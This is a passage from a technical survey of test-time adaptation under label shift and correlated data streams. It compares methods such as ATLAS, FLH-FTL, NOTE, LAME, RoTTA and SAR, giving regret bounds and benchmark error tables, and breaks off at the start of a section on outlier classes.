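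Wu and colleagues tested the methods on 100,000 CIFAR-10 images that arrived one at a time. At one extreme, 55% of the images showed dogs and each of the other nine classes made up 5%. At the other, cats made up 55% and every other class, including dogs, made up 5%. The table gives error rates for a steady change from dogs to cats and for repeated switches between them. The fixed windows average only the most recent estimates.

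| Method | Steady change (%) | Switch every 100 (%) | Switch every 1,000 (%) | Switch every 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed correction | 10.24 | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Follow-the-history | 10.36 | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Window of 100 | 10.19 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.52 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.53 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
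| Gradient descent, smooth loss | 9.75 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

Follow-the-history matches the best fixed correction, as guaranteed, but a window of 1,000 beats both by more than two points when switches are rare. A window as long as the interval between switches does badly because, during the first half of each phase, most of its data come from the previous phase.

The advantage of windows disappeared on real data. On 58,437 computer-science paper abstracts from 23 subject categories, taken in order of submission, the frozen model had an error of 27.2% and a window of 100 had 30.1%. Follow-the-history and gradient descent both came close to the best fixed correction, at 25.6%.

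### How much history to use

With $n$ samples per round, averaging over $W$ rounds gives an estimate with noise of about $1/\sqrt{Wn}$. If the proportions drift by $\Delta$ per round, the average also lags behind by about $W\Delta$. The sum of the two is smallest at

$$W^*=\left(\frac{1}{2\Delta\sqrt n}\right)^{2/3}$$

For 10 samples per round and a drift of 0.001, this is about 29 rounds, ignoring constants.

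| Window (rounds) | Noise | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 29 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 300 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.318 |

The same calculation explains the form of the dynamic regret bounds below. At the best window, the error per round is proportional to $\Delta^{1/3}$. Over $T$ rounds of steady drift, the total variation $V_T$ is proportional to $T\Delta$, so the total error is proportional to $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The average regret therefore halves with eight times as many rounds if $V_T$ stays fixed, but levels off above zero if the drift never stops.

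If the share of ill patients jumps from 10% to 50%, the 29-round window still contains 24 old rounds five rounds later and gives an estimate of 17%. The last old round leaves the window 29 rounds after the jump. A five-round window drops the old rounds after only five, but its noise is 0.14 even when the proportions are constant.

An ensemble removes the need to choose a single window. It can keep several averages that started at different times and weight them by how well they have predicted the incoming estimates. While the class proportions are stable, long averages predict best. After the jump, an average that started at the jump contains only new data, and after three rounds its noise is down to 0.18, less than half the size of the jump.

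Another approach is to choose the window from the data. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, keep doubling the window as long as the longer window's average stays close to the shorter one's. They prove that this does almost as well as the best window for a known rate of drift. However, the doubling stops only when the two averages differ by more than four times the noise bound, so in the clinic the method would take at least 40 rounds to detect the jump, even ignoring the constants in that bound.

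### ATLAS: an ensemble of learning rates

Bai and colleagues apply gradient descent to the classifier's own weights. Their loss estimate is not always convex, because a negative estimated share, such as −29%, flips the sign of that class's part of the loss. But their proof only requires the estimate to be convex on average, which it is whenever the underlying loss is convex. That is true for logistic regression, or for the last layer of a network with the rest frozen, but not for a whole deep network.

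The learning rate $\eta$ plays the part of the window, since large steps forget quickly and small steps average out noise. Bai and colleagues bound the dynamic regret of a single learner by

$$O\!\left(\eta T+\frac1\eta+\sqrt{\frac{V_T T}{\eta}}\right)$$

The best learning rate is proportional to $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, where $V_T$ is the total change in class proportions over $T$ rounds, but nobody can measure $V_T$ without labels. ATLAS therefore runs several learners, each with twice the learning rate of the one before. Nine learners are enough for 10,000 rounds. A second algorithm averages the learners' weights, giving more influence to those with lower total estimated loss. ATLAS achieves the same order of regret as the best single learning rate.

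On artificial data with 100 samples per round, ATLAS had an error of 4.3% when the proportions switched abruptly, compared with 6.2% for one learner with a small fixed rate and 7.9% for the frozen model. Under slow linear change, ATLAS matched the single learner at 5.4%, and follow-the-history did best, at 4.7%. ATLAS can also be slow to react to a jump after a long calm period. Its weights depend on losses since the start, so a fast learner must first offset the extra loss that noise caused while nothing was changing.

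Bai and colleagues extended ATLAS with "hints", guesses about the next round based on earlier patterns. If $G_T$ measures the hints' error, the bound becomes $O\big((V_T\,G_T\,T)^{1/3}\big)$. $G_T$ is at most of order $T$, so bad hints do not worsen the order of the bound. On the abrupt switches, a hint based on periodicity lowered the error from 4.3% to 3.4%. A hint that used the current round's unlabelled samples reached 3.3%, but the theorem requires hints to be independent of those samples.

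### Tracking the proportions by regression

Baby and colleagues estimate the class proportions separately from the classifier. Each round's estimate $\hat p_t$ equals the true $p_t$ plus noise, so following $p_t$ is online regression, which means tracking a changing value through noisy observations. Their main method, FLH-FTL, computes $r_t$ with an ensemble of running averages of the kind described above, then uses $r_t$ to correct the source model's outputs.

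If the loss changes by at most $G$ times any change in the assumed proportions, then

$$\text{dynamic regret}\le G\sum_{t=1}^T\|r_t-p_t\|$$

A good regression method keeps the sum of squared errors to about $T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the errors is then at most about $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$. The loss need not be convex in the model's parameters, so the source model can be a deep network or a random forest.

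The table gives the bounds as the papers state them. $K$ is the number of classes, $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change, $c$ grows as the confusion matrix becomes harder to invert, and $\sigma$ is that matrix's smallest singular value. $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Regret | Bound | Convex loss required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-history | static, per round | $2L\frac{\ln T}{T}+4Lc\sqrt{\frac{K\ln T}{T}}$ | no |
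| Gradient descent | static, per round | $L\sqrt{2/T}$ | yes |
| ATLAS | dynamic, total | $O(\max\{V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3},\sqrt T\})$ | yes, on average |
| FLH-FTL | dynamic, total | $\tilde O\big(\frac{K^{1/6}T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}}{\sigma^{2/3}}+\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\sigma}\big)$ | no |

The static bounds do not depend on $V_T$. Baby and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on $\max\{T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3},\sqrt T\}$ in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

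The two dynamic regret bounds use different benchmarks. ATLAS is compared with the best classifier of its type for each round, while FLH-FTL is compared with the source model corrected by the true proportions. FLH-FTL can therefore have low regret and still make many mistakes if the source model is inaccurate. Its proof assumes an exact confusion matrix, which Baby and colleagues justify by limiting $T$ to the order of $\sqrt N$. With 10,000 source examples, that is about 100 rounds, ignoring constants, but their experiments ran for 1,000.

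Both groups tested CIFAR-10 with random switches in the proportions and 10 images per round, but their rankings differ.

| Method | Error in Bai and colleagues, 10,000 rounds (%) | Error in Baby and colleagues, 1,000 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 20.8 | 16 |
| Follow-the-history | 17.1 | 11 |
| Single gradient learner | 15.9 | 14 |
| ATLAS | 15.0 | 13 |
| FLH-FTL | – | 10 |
| Correction with true proportions | – | 5.4 |

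ATLAS beats follow-the-history in one test and loses to it in the other. A likely reason is that Baby and colleagues deliberately held back little labelled source data for adaptation. When they held back more, the rival methods improved, while FLH-FTL performed about the same. The shorter stream may also have hurt ATLAS.

FLH-FTL's error is only about one percentage point lower than follow-the-history's, and under smooth seasonal change on CIFAR-10 both had 11% error. Knowing the true class proportions would have nearly halved FLH-FTL's error under random switches, so with 10 images per round it still misses much of the possible gain.

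### Newer methods

*Efficient Non-stationary Online Learning by Wavelets* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a single model and a change detector. The detector splits the sequence of estimates into short-lived fluctuations and longer trends, discards small fluctuations as noise, and restarts the model when the remaining change exceeds a threshold. The regret is still of order $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms, and the method processes nearly five times as many samples per second as ATLAS with about half the storage. On CIFAR-10 with abrupt switches, the gradient version had an error of 14.7%, compared with 15.2% for ATLAS. However, Qian and colleagues chose a different detector setting for each type of shift, and a user can't do that without knowing how the proportions will change.

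A classifier can have low average regret and still perform badly for a week at the start of an epidemic. In *An adaptive transfer learning perspective on classification in non-stationary environments*, Reeve (2024) proves regret bounds for each moment as well as for the average, in the two-class case. His method fits polynomials to the recent past, so it can follow a trend, and the theory allows occasional jumps between smooth stretches.

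*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts expectation-maximisation to streams. It updates a running summary instead of going through all $N$ samples again at each iteration. This reduces the computation from order $NK$ to order $K$. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) combines the predictions of learners trained on different stretches of history, but leaves learning from limited feedback to future work.

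*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that label-shift methods typically assume a batch of target samples. Zhang and colleagues list a streaming version of their LEIP estimator as future work.

### Updating the features as well

The methods above keep the network's features fixed. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, add feature updates to six of them, in three steps:

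1. The existing method updates its correction or last layer using the current samples.
2. Every $\tau$ rounds, the network takes a gradient step on the samples collected since the last feature update, using a task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.
3. For methods that correct outputs, the last layer is trained again on stored source data and recalibrated, because the correction formula needs a model that fits the source proportions.

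The order matters because the loss estimate is unbiased only if the model does not depend on the current samples. When Wu, Datta and colleagues updated the features first, FLH-FTL's error rose from 7.5% to 8.3%. The next table shows FLH-FTL's error and running time on CIFAR-10 for different intervals between feature updates, over 1,000 rounds of 10 images each with smoothly varying class proportions.

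| Feature updates | Error (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Every round | 11.2 | 285 |
| Every 10 rounds | 9.9 | 29.9 |
| Every 50 rounds | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Every 100 rounds | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Every 500 rounds | 11.7 | 1.9 |

An update based on only ten images is noisy, while waiting 500 rounds between updates allows only two of them. The third step can't be run without stored source data, but even then, updating every 100 rounds gives an error of 10.4%, which is lower than with no feature updates.

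These gains may seem surprising, since under label shift each class looks the same as before. One explanation from Wu, Datta and colleagues is that the source model had not seen enough data to learn the best features, so more images help even without labels. This fits their experiment, which used only 10,000 training images. A model trained on much more data might gain less.

Wu, Datta and colleagues bound the average loss by the loss of the updated features with perfectly known class proportions, plus a term for the error in estimating those proportions. Their theorem does not guarantee that the updates improve the features. In a separate check using labels, they found that the updates improved the features in all eight settings they tried.

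### When appearance changes too

All the regret bounds assume that the source confusion matrix stays correct. With the old scanner from the last section, the clinic's estimate settles at 29% ill instead of 50%, however many patients arrive. Averaging removes noise but not this bias, so the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

A scanner that deteriorates gradually is harder to detect. Positive results slowly become rarer, and the method treats this as a decline in illness. An ensemble or restart rule then increases the error by discarding the older, more accurate estimates as out of date.

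Updating the features may help if it restores their distribution within each class, as generalised label shift requires. Wu, Datta and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, fog and pixelation while the class proportions changed. Feature updates lowered the error of all six methods under each corruption. But each stream had only one type of corruption, and they leave streams with changing corruption types to future work.

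## Streams in which neighbouring samples share a class

The methods in the previous section treat each round of data as a fair sample of the current class proportions. That assumption fails under temporal correlation, when neighbouring samples tend to share a class.

When neighbouring samples share a class, each batch is skewed even if the stream as a whole is balanced. Unlike a lasting change in class proportions, this skew soon passes. Suppose a clinic X-rays broken bones in the morning and lungs in the afternoon. A correction based on the last hour's images works until noon but fails just afterwards. If the clinic stopped treating fractures altogether, a correction for the new class proportions should stay in place.

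Researchers usually simulate correlation by reordering a balanced test set using a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller its parameter $\delta$, usually 0.1, the more a few classes dominate each stretch of the stream. On ImageNet-C, which has few images per class, they often sort the images by class instead.

### How recomputed statistics erase a class

Suppose a feature inside the network has the value 2 for class A and 0 for class B. In a balanced batch its mean is 1, so after normalisation A images have the value +1 and B images −1, and the later layers have learned to tell the classes apart by the sign. If a batch contains only one class, its mean is 2 for A or 0 for B. Subtracting that mean gives every image the value 0 in either case, so the feature no longer carries any information about the class.

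A partly skewed batch harms the common class more than the rare one. If 90% of its images are A, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so normalisation maps A images to 0.33 and B images to −3. This puts A images close to the boundary and B images far from it, on their own side.

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, observed this pattern in real networks. Their source model was 95.0% accurate on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. Recomputing its normalization statistics on single-class batches of the same images lowered accuracy by 75.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell most for the class that filled the batch, while it fell less for rare and absent classes and sometimes rose slightly. The loss came mainly from the later layers, where the classes form well-separated clusters and subtracting one cluster's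 mean moves its images straight towards the decision boundary.

### How entropy minimisation loses the absent class

Suppose class A lies at +1 on a line, class B at −1 and the decision boundary at 0. The prediction for an image becomes more confident as the boundary moves away from it. Minimising entropy therefore moves the boundary left for A images and right for B images. In a balanced batch, these shifts cancel.

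In a run of batches that contain only A, the boundary drifts left because no B images push it back, and it may pass −1, where the B images would be. Boudiaf and colleagues illustrate this with two batches of one class followed by a batch of the other, which the model then assigns entirely to the first class. When B images return, they don't move the boundary back, because they now lie on A's side, and making the model more confident about them moves it further left. The updates shrink as the A predictions become more certain, so whether the boundary passes −1 depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

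### The same images in two orders

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect by giving several methods the same images in both mixed and correlated order. The tests used a ResNet-18, batches of 64 and the highest corruption severity. The paper's own method is also called NOTE.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, mixed → correlated error (%) | CIFAR-100-C, mixed → correlated error (%) |
|---|---|---|
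| Frozen source model | 42.3 → 42.3 | 66.6 → 66.6 |
| Recomputed statistics | 21.6 → 73.4 | 46.6 → 65.0 |
| Running average of statistics | 21.7 → 63.6 | 46.5 → 49.6 |
| Tent | 18.8 → 76.4 | 40.3 → 66.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 → 75.5 | 44.3 → 64.2 |
| LAME | 44.1 → 36.2 | 68.8 → 63.3 |
| NOTE | 20.1 → 21.1 | 46.4 → 47.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent more than halves the frozen model's error when the images are mixed and nearly doubles it when they are correlated. Most of that increase comes from the normalisation, since recomputing its statistics without any learning already raises the error to 73.4%. A running average of the statistics helps little on CIFAR-10-C but almost solves the problem on CIFAR-100-C.

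Gong and colleagues also tested streams whose samples are naturally correlated. They trained a model on frames from KITTI, a set of driving recordings, and tested it on KITTI frames with artificial rain. The error was 12.3% for the frozen model, 39.6% for Tent and 10.9% for NOTE. Tent clearly raised the error, but NOTE's improvement over the frozen model was smaller than the variation between its three runs. The improvement was clearer on HARTH, a dataset of people's movements recorded with body-worn sensors, where the error was 62.6% for the frozen model, 64.1% for Tent and 51.0% for NOTE.

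### NOTE: per-image normalisation and a balanced memory

NOTE changes both the normalisation and the choice of images for learning. Its normalisation layer starts from the stored statistics and corrects them separately for each image, but only if the image differs from them by more than chance would explain. With $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma$ for a channel's stored mean and standard deviation, and $\tilde\mu$ for the mean over the $L$ positions of one image, the layer uses

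$$\mu = \bar\mu + \psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\ \frac{\alpha\bar\sigma}{\sqrt L}\right)$$

The function $\psi$ returns zero if the difference is smaller than the second argument, and otherwise shrinks the difference by that argument. The layer treats the variance the same way.

In the example above, with $\bar\mu=1$, $\bar\sigma=1$, $L=64$ and the usual $\alpha=4$, the tolerance is 0.5. An A image has a mean of 2, so the layer subtracts 1.5, leaving 0.5 before rescaling. Subtracting the image's own mean would have left 0. No other image affects the result, so NOTE can also classify images one at a time.

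NOTE learns from a memory of 64 images and their predicted labels. When the memory is full, a new image from an under-represented class replaces a random image from the largest class. A new image from the largest class can only replace another image of that class. The probability that it does so falls as more images of the class arrive, which keeps the memory spread evenly over the whole past stream. After every 64 test images, NOTE updates its running statistics from the memory and takes one gradient step to minimise entropy on it.

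Most of NOTE's improvement comes from its normalisation layer. On correlated CIFAR-10-C, the layer lowered the error from 42.3% to 24.6% without any adaptation, and the memory lowered it further to 21.1%. The layer is also NOTE's main drawback, because Gong and colleagues put it into the network before training, so someone with an ordinary trained classifier would have to retrain it. The memory also loses some accuracy on mixed streams. On mixed CIFAR-10-C, NOTE had an error of 20.1% with the memory, but 17.6% when it learned directly from the incoming batches.

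### LAME: correcting the outputs of a batch

LAME uses correlation as evidence. It leaves the network frozen and adjusts the class probabilities of a whole batch so that images with similar features get similar labels. Let $q_i$ be the source model's probabilities for image $i$, $z_i$ the corrected ones, and $w_{ij}$ the similarity of two images' features. LAME minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j$$

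The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from the source model. The second rewards agreement between similar images. Boudiaf and colleagues solve this by repeating one update until the values settle:

$$z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{q_{ik}\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\big)}{\sum_{k'}q_{ik'}\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk'}\big)}$$

Suppose the source model gives a blurred image a 40% probability of being A, and gives two similar images in the batch, each with a weight of 1, a 90% probability of being A. The exponents are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the first update raises the blurred image's probability of being A to 77%.

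When neighbouring images share a class, LAME is usually right to give similar images the same label. Across three correlated test streams, it improved on the frozen model by an average of 6.7 percentage points. It took about half the time and half the memory of Tent because it computes no gradients. In a mixed batch, the most similar image may well belong to another class, and LAME slightly lowers accuracy. The drop was about half a point at worst in Boudiaf and colleagues' tests, and 1.8 points on CIFAR-10-C in Gong and colleagues' tests.

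LAME also keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so it handles fog no better after an hour of foggy images than it did at the start. If the source model is wrong about most of a batch, LAME spreads the mistakes by pushing similar samples towards the same label.

### RoTTA: correlated and changing at once

NOTE and LAME deal with correlation, but conditions may change at the same time, as when a car leaves the motorway and drives into rain. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) combined both in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, running through the 15 corruptions without a reset while neighbouring images tended to share a class. Their method, RoTTA, has three parts.

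1. It normalises with running statistics, which start at the source values and move 5% of the way towards those of a memory at each update.
2. The memory holds 64 images and reserves an equal share for each predicted class. Within a class, RoTTA discards old and uncertain images first, because an image from a past corruption says little about the present one.
3. A student learns from a slowly averaged teacher, as in CoTTA, but only on images from the memory, with less weight on older ones. An image that arrived 64 images ago counts about half as much as a new one. RoTTA trains only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.

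| Method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| CoTTA | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| LAME | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, NOTE's error rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. The comparison may be unfair to NOTE, because Yuan and colleagues used published networks that had not been trained with NOTE's layers. But NOTE's memory does not distinguish between old and new conditions, which is a plausible weakness when the corruption keeps changing.

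Each of RoTTA's three parts reduces its error on CIFAR-10-C. The error rose to 75.4% with ordinary recomputed statistics, to 47.1% without the memory, and to 78.2% when plain entropy minimisation replaced the teacher and student.

RoTTA is more stable but adapts slowly at first. On the first corruption of CIFAR-100-C, its error was 31.8%, slightly above the frozen model's 30.8%. It also requires the device to store recent images, which may be a problem with medical or private data. On long streams, RoTTA's averaged teacher delays collapse but does not prevent it.

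### SAR and networks without batch normalisation

A network can avoid erasing the feature by normalising each image separately. Group normalisation computes a mean and variance over a group of channels within one image, while layer normalisation, which vision transformers normally use, computes them over all the channels. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with these layers adapt more steadily than networks with batch normalisation when a stream is sorted by class, mixes several corruptions or arrives one image at a time.

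Entropy minimisation can still make them collapse. Shortly before a collapse, Niu and colleagues saw the gradients grow suddenly, then shrink almost to zero once the model gave every image the same label. Their method, SAR, limits the effect of images that produce large gradients. It first skips images with high prediction entropy, using the same threshold as EATA. Some confident images also produce large gradients, so SAR then seeks weights at which entropy stays low even after a small disturbance $\epsilon$:

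$$\min_\Theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} E(x;\Theta+\epsilon)$$

SAR does this with two gradients. The first shows which change to the weights, of length $\rho=0.05$, would raise entropy $E$ most. SAR computes the second at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. In a flat region, one bad update does little harm. As a last safeguard, SAR restores the source weights if average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

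The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network and method | Sorted by class (%) | 15 corruptions mixed (%) | One image at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation, frozen | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| The same with Tent | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation, frozen | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| The same with Tent | 22.0 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| The same with EATA | 31.6 | 38.1 | 36.5 |
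| The same with SAR | 37.2 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| The same with Tent | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| The same with EATA | 49.9 | 55.7 | 46.6 |
| The same with SAR | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

Changing the normalisation alone makes Tent useful on two of the three transformer streams. SAR beats EATA by a wide margin on the class-sorted stream and a small one on mixed corruptions. EATA does better in one case, using images from the original conditions that SAR does not need.

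Some failures are not visible in the averages. On the class-sorted stream, SAR lowered the group-normalised ResNet's accuracy from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion and from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow. On the transformer, SAR avoided collapse on snow and frost only because of the reset. In one comparison, the reset raised accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1%.

SAR computes an extra gradient but took only slightly longer than Tent, 115 seconds compared with 110 for 50,000 images, probably because it skips many of them. Its main drawback is that it restricts the choice of network, so someone with a batch-normalised classifier would have to switch to a different one.

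Resetting the model after every image also makes the order irrelevant. MEMO adapts the model to altered copies of one image, then restores the source weights before the next. It reached 39.1% with the transformer on each of the three streams, but it took 55,980 seconds to process the same 50,000 images with the ResNet, and the resets prevent it from using earlier images to improve its predictions on later ones.

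Later work has tried to reduce the dependence on entropy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties on redundancy and inequity in the network's features, because features, like predictions, can collapse. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) criticises SAR for relying on the source model's confidence staying meaningful after a shift. A corruption may produce confident mistakes, which pass SAR's filter. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) returns to normalisation. It divides a mixed stream into groups and normalises each separately, with good results on both ResNets and transformers.

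*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OriTTA for images that arrive one at a time. Before deployment, OriTTA uses the source model to fix a target direction in feature space for each class. It then moves selected features towards the target of their predicted class. It also stores one image per predicted class, which limits changes to the features of classes currently absent from the stream. If reclassifying the stored images reveals a collapse, OriTTA resets the model. With one image at a time, it had the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C in all 16 combinations of four networks, two protocols and two stream orders. The fixed targets cannot drift as a teacher's labels do, but a wrong prediction still moves a feature towards the wrong target.

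### When appearance and class proportions change together

In the streams above, the class totals stayed balanced. But when a model moves from a city to a forest, it sees different light and far more trees, and this change in class proportions lasts. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied this case with models trained on unbalanced data. These models already favour the classes that were common in training, and entropy minimisation strengthens that bias.

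Their label shift adapter is a small network that takes an estimate of the current class proportions and returns adjustments to the classifier's last layer. Park and colleagues train it on labelled source data before deployment, with the loss

$$-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}_y\big(\hat y+\tau\log\pi_s\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the vector of class scores and $\pi_s$ the vector of source proportions. Training adds $\tau\log\pi_s$ to the scores, so the model learns scores that leave this term out. These scores suit the source proportions at $\tau=0$, equal proportions at $\tau=1$ and reversed source proportions at $\tau=2$. The adapter learns all three cases. During deployment it receives a running average of the model's predictions, while Tent or a similar method adapts the normalisation layers.

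The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10-C for a model trained on data in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. In the first and last columns, the most common test class is 50 times as frequent as the rarest.

| Method | Similar to training (%) | Equal classes (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Tent | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 |
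| Tent with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 |
| NOTE's layers, no memory | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| NOTE | 76.3 | 62.0 | 49.5 |
| NOTE's layers, output correction | 78.9 | 58.9 | 39.7 |
| NOTE's layers, balancing loss | 76.5 | 56.4 | 46.6 |
| NOTE's layers, adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 |

With reversed proportions, the adapter adds 22 points when used with NOTE's layers but leaves Tent below the frozen model. The skewed batches still distort Tent's statistics, so both the batch statistics and the changed proportions need correcting. Correcting the outputs for the estimated proportions, the standard remedy for pure label shift, made the results worse in the reversed case, probably because the estimate reflected the model's bias toward the classes that used to be common.

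Besides needing an extra training stage, the adapter can barely distinguish some streams with very different class proportions. Park and colleagues found training more stable when they reduced the proportions to a single number, an average of the classes' ranks by training frequency. A stream that contains only the middle-ranked class then gives about the same number as one split between the most common and the rarest classes. The tests do not measure how much this matters, because they used proportions that follow the training order or its reverse.

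Correcting class proportions also helps outside vision. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates the class proportions of each batch of table rows, adjusts the model's confidence and corrects its outputs, all without changing weights. On a credit-risk dataset, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) from 53.2% to 65.8%. LAME and SAR both fell to 50.0%, which is chance level for two classes. Kim and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the fact that similar rows often have different labels, which makes both similarity and confidence unreliable guides.

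#### Adapting only some channels

Vianna and colleagues recompute the statistics of some channels and keep the stored statistics for the rest. Before deployment, they feed the network labelled source images of one class at a time and measure how much each channel's mean and standard deviation change. The statistics of the feature that reads 2 for A and 0 for B change a lot, so it would keep its stored values. Those of a channel that responds mainly to brightness hardly change, so recomputing them is safe. The share of protected channels grows from none in the first layer to all of them in the last. The method runs twice on each batch, first treating all classes as equally likely and then weighting the channel scores by its own first predictions.

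On clean single-class batches, the method lost 8.0 points relative to the source model, compared with 75.1 for recomputing everything. At the highest corruption severity, it gained 3.8 points, while full recomputation lost 42.2. Depth explains most of the protection, since choosing channels at random, with the same number protected in each layer, already reduced the loss on clean images to 21.9 points.

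Vianna and colleagues also trained a model to detect fatty liver on ultrasound images from one hospital and tested it on images from another. Their selective method consistently beat the source model when the test batch contained only healthy livers. When the batch contained only fatty livers, it beat the source model only under severe added noise. LAME classified nearly every patient in the fatty group correctly and none in the healthy group, so it must have labelled almost everyone as having fatty liver. The selective method needs labelled source data before deployment, works only with batch normalisation, and took 0.89 seconds, compared with 0.39 for full recomputation.

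#### Aligning features with the source

In *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, Wang, Chi and colleagues keep the normalisation statistics fixed after the first batch and train the scales and shifts to return each channel's mean and variance to their source averages. Every batch then has the same target, whatever classes it contains. A second loss reduces the entropy of confident predictions. The method resets if the mismatch suddenly grows, since this suggests a new domain.

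On correlated streams with one corruption at a time, the method's error was 24.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 31.6% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 27.6% and 43.5% for RoTTA. On a class-sorted sequence of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, its error was 68.6%, compared with 70.7% for LAME and 82.0% for the frozen model.

These results for LAME differ sharply from earlier ones. On correlated CIFAR-100-C, with the same type of network and the same $\delta$, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 68.3%, far above the frozen model's 46.5%, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found 40.5%. Different batch sizes or similarity settings might explain the gap, but it is too large to judge from either figure how well LAME works on that benchmark.

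Alignment can also, in theory, remove a feature difference that identifies the class. In an all-A batch, the feature from the first example has a mean of 2, and the loss pulls it towards the source mean of 1 even if the images are perfectly clear. An all-B batch pulls it the other way, so the small steps roughly cancel over a balanced stream. If A becomes permanently more common, the steps no longer cancel, and the method starts to remove the difference. The reordered corruption benchmarks cannot reveal this because their class totals are balanced.

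### Balancing by predicted class when the proportions have changed

NOTE and RoTTA both learn from a memory with roughly equal numbers of each predicted class. Other methods add a loss that encourages an even spread of predictions, and ROID encourages balance more mildly by favouring unusual predictions. Balancing makes sense when a batch is skewed but the stream as a whole is balanced. Boudiaf and colleagues call class-balance constraints "irrelevant (or even detrimental)" for test-time adaptation, because the stream may not be balanced.

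Park and colleagues' results support the objection to the loss more than the objection to the memory. Adding the balancing loss to NOTE's layers lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 46.6% with reversed proportions and from 62.2% to 56.4% with equal classes, so a false assumption about the proportions can't be the only reason for the drop. NOTE's balanced memory changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in any of the three columns, so it did not correct the model's preference for the old common classes.

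Even when neighbouring samples share a class, if the classes are equally common across the whole stream, balancing the memory by class adds little over sampling the past at random. In a comparison by Gong and colleagues, the random memory had the lower error on CIFAR-10-C (20.5% against 21.1%), and the balanced one on CIFAR-100-C (47.0% against 48.2%). Most of the memory's benefit seems to come from keeping samples from before the latest batch.

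A balanced memory becomes risky if some classes disappear for good. Suppose there are ten classes, the stream now contains only class A, and the model labels 80% of the images correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes. A memory of 64 images that gives every predicted class an equal share eventually holds about six images labelled A and 58 labelled as something else. All 58 of those labels are wrong, so about 90% of the images used for training are mislabelled, compared with 20% of the stream. RoTTA's preference for confident predictions would remove some of these mistakes, but not the confident ones.

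## Streams that contain outliers and unknown classes

An outlier is an input that belongs to none of the classes the model knows, so every label the model can give it is wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues' term for the mixture aside, the standard description of such a stream is short. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, write it as

$$P_{\text{stream}} = (1-\kappa)\,P_{\text{known}} + \kappa\,P_{\text{unknown}}$$

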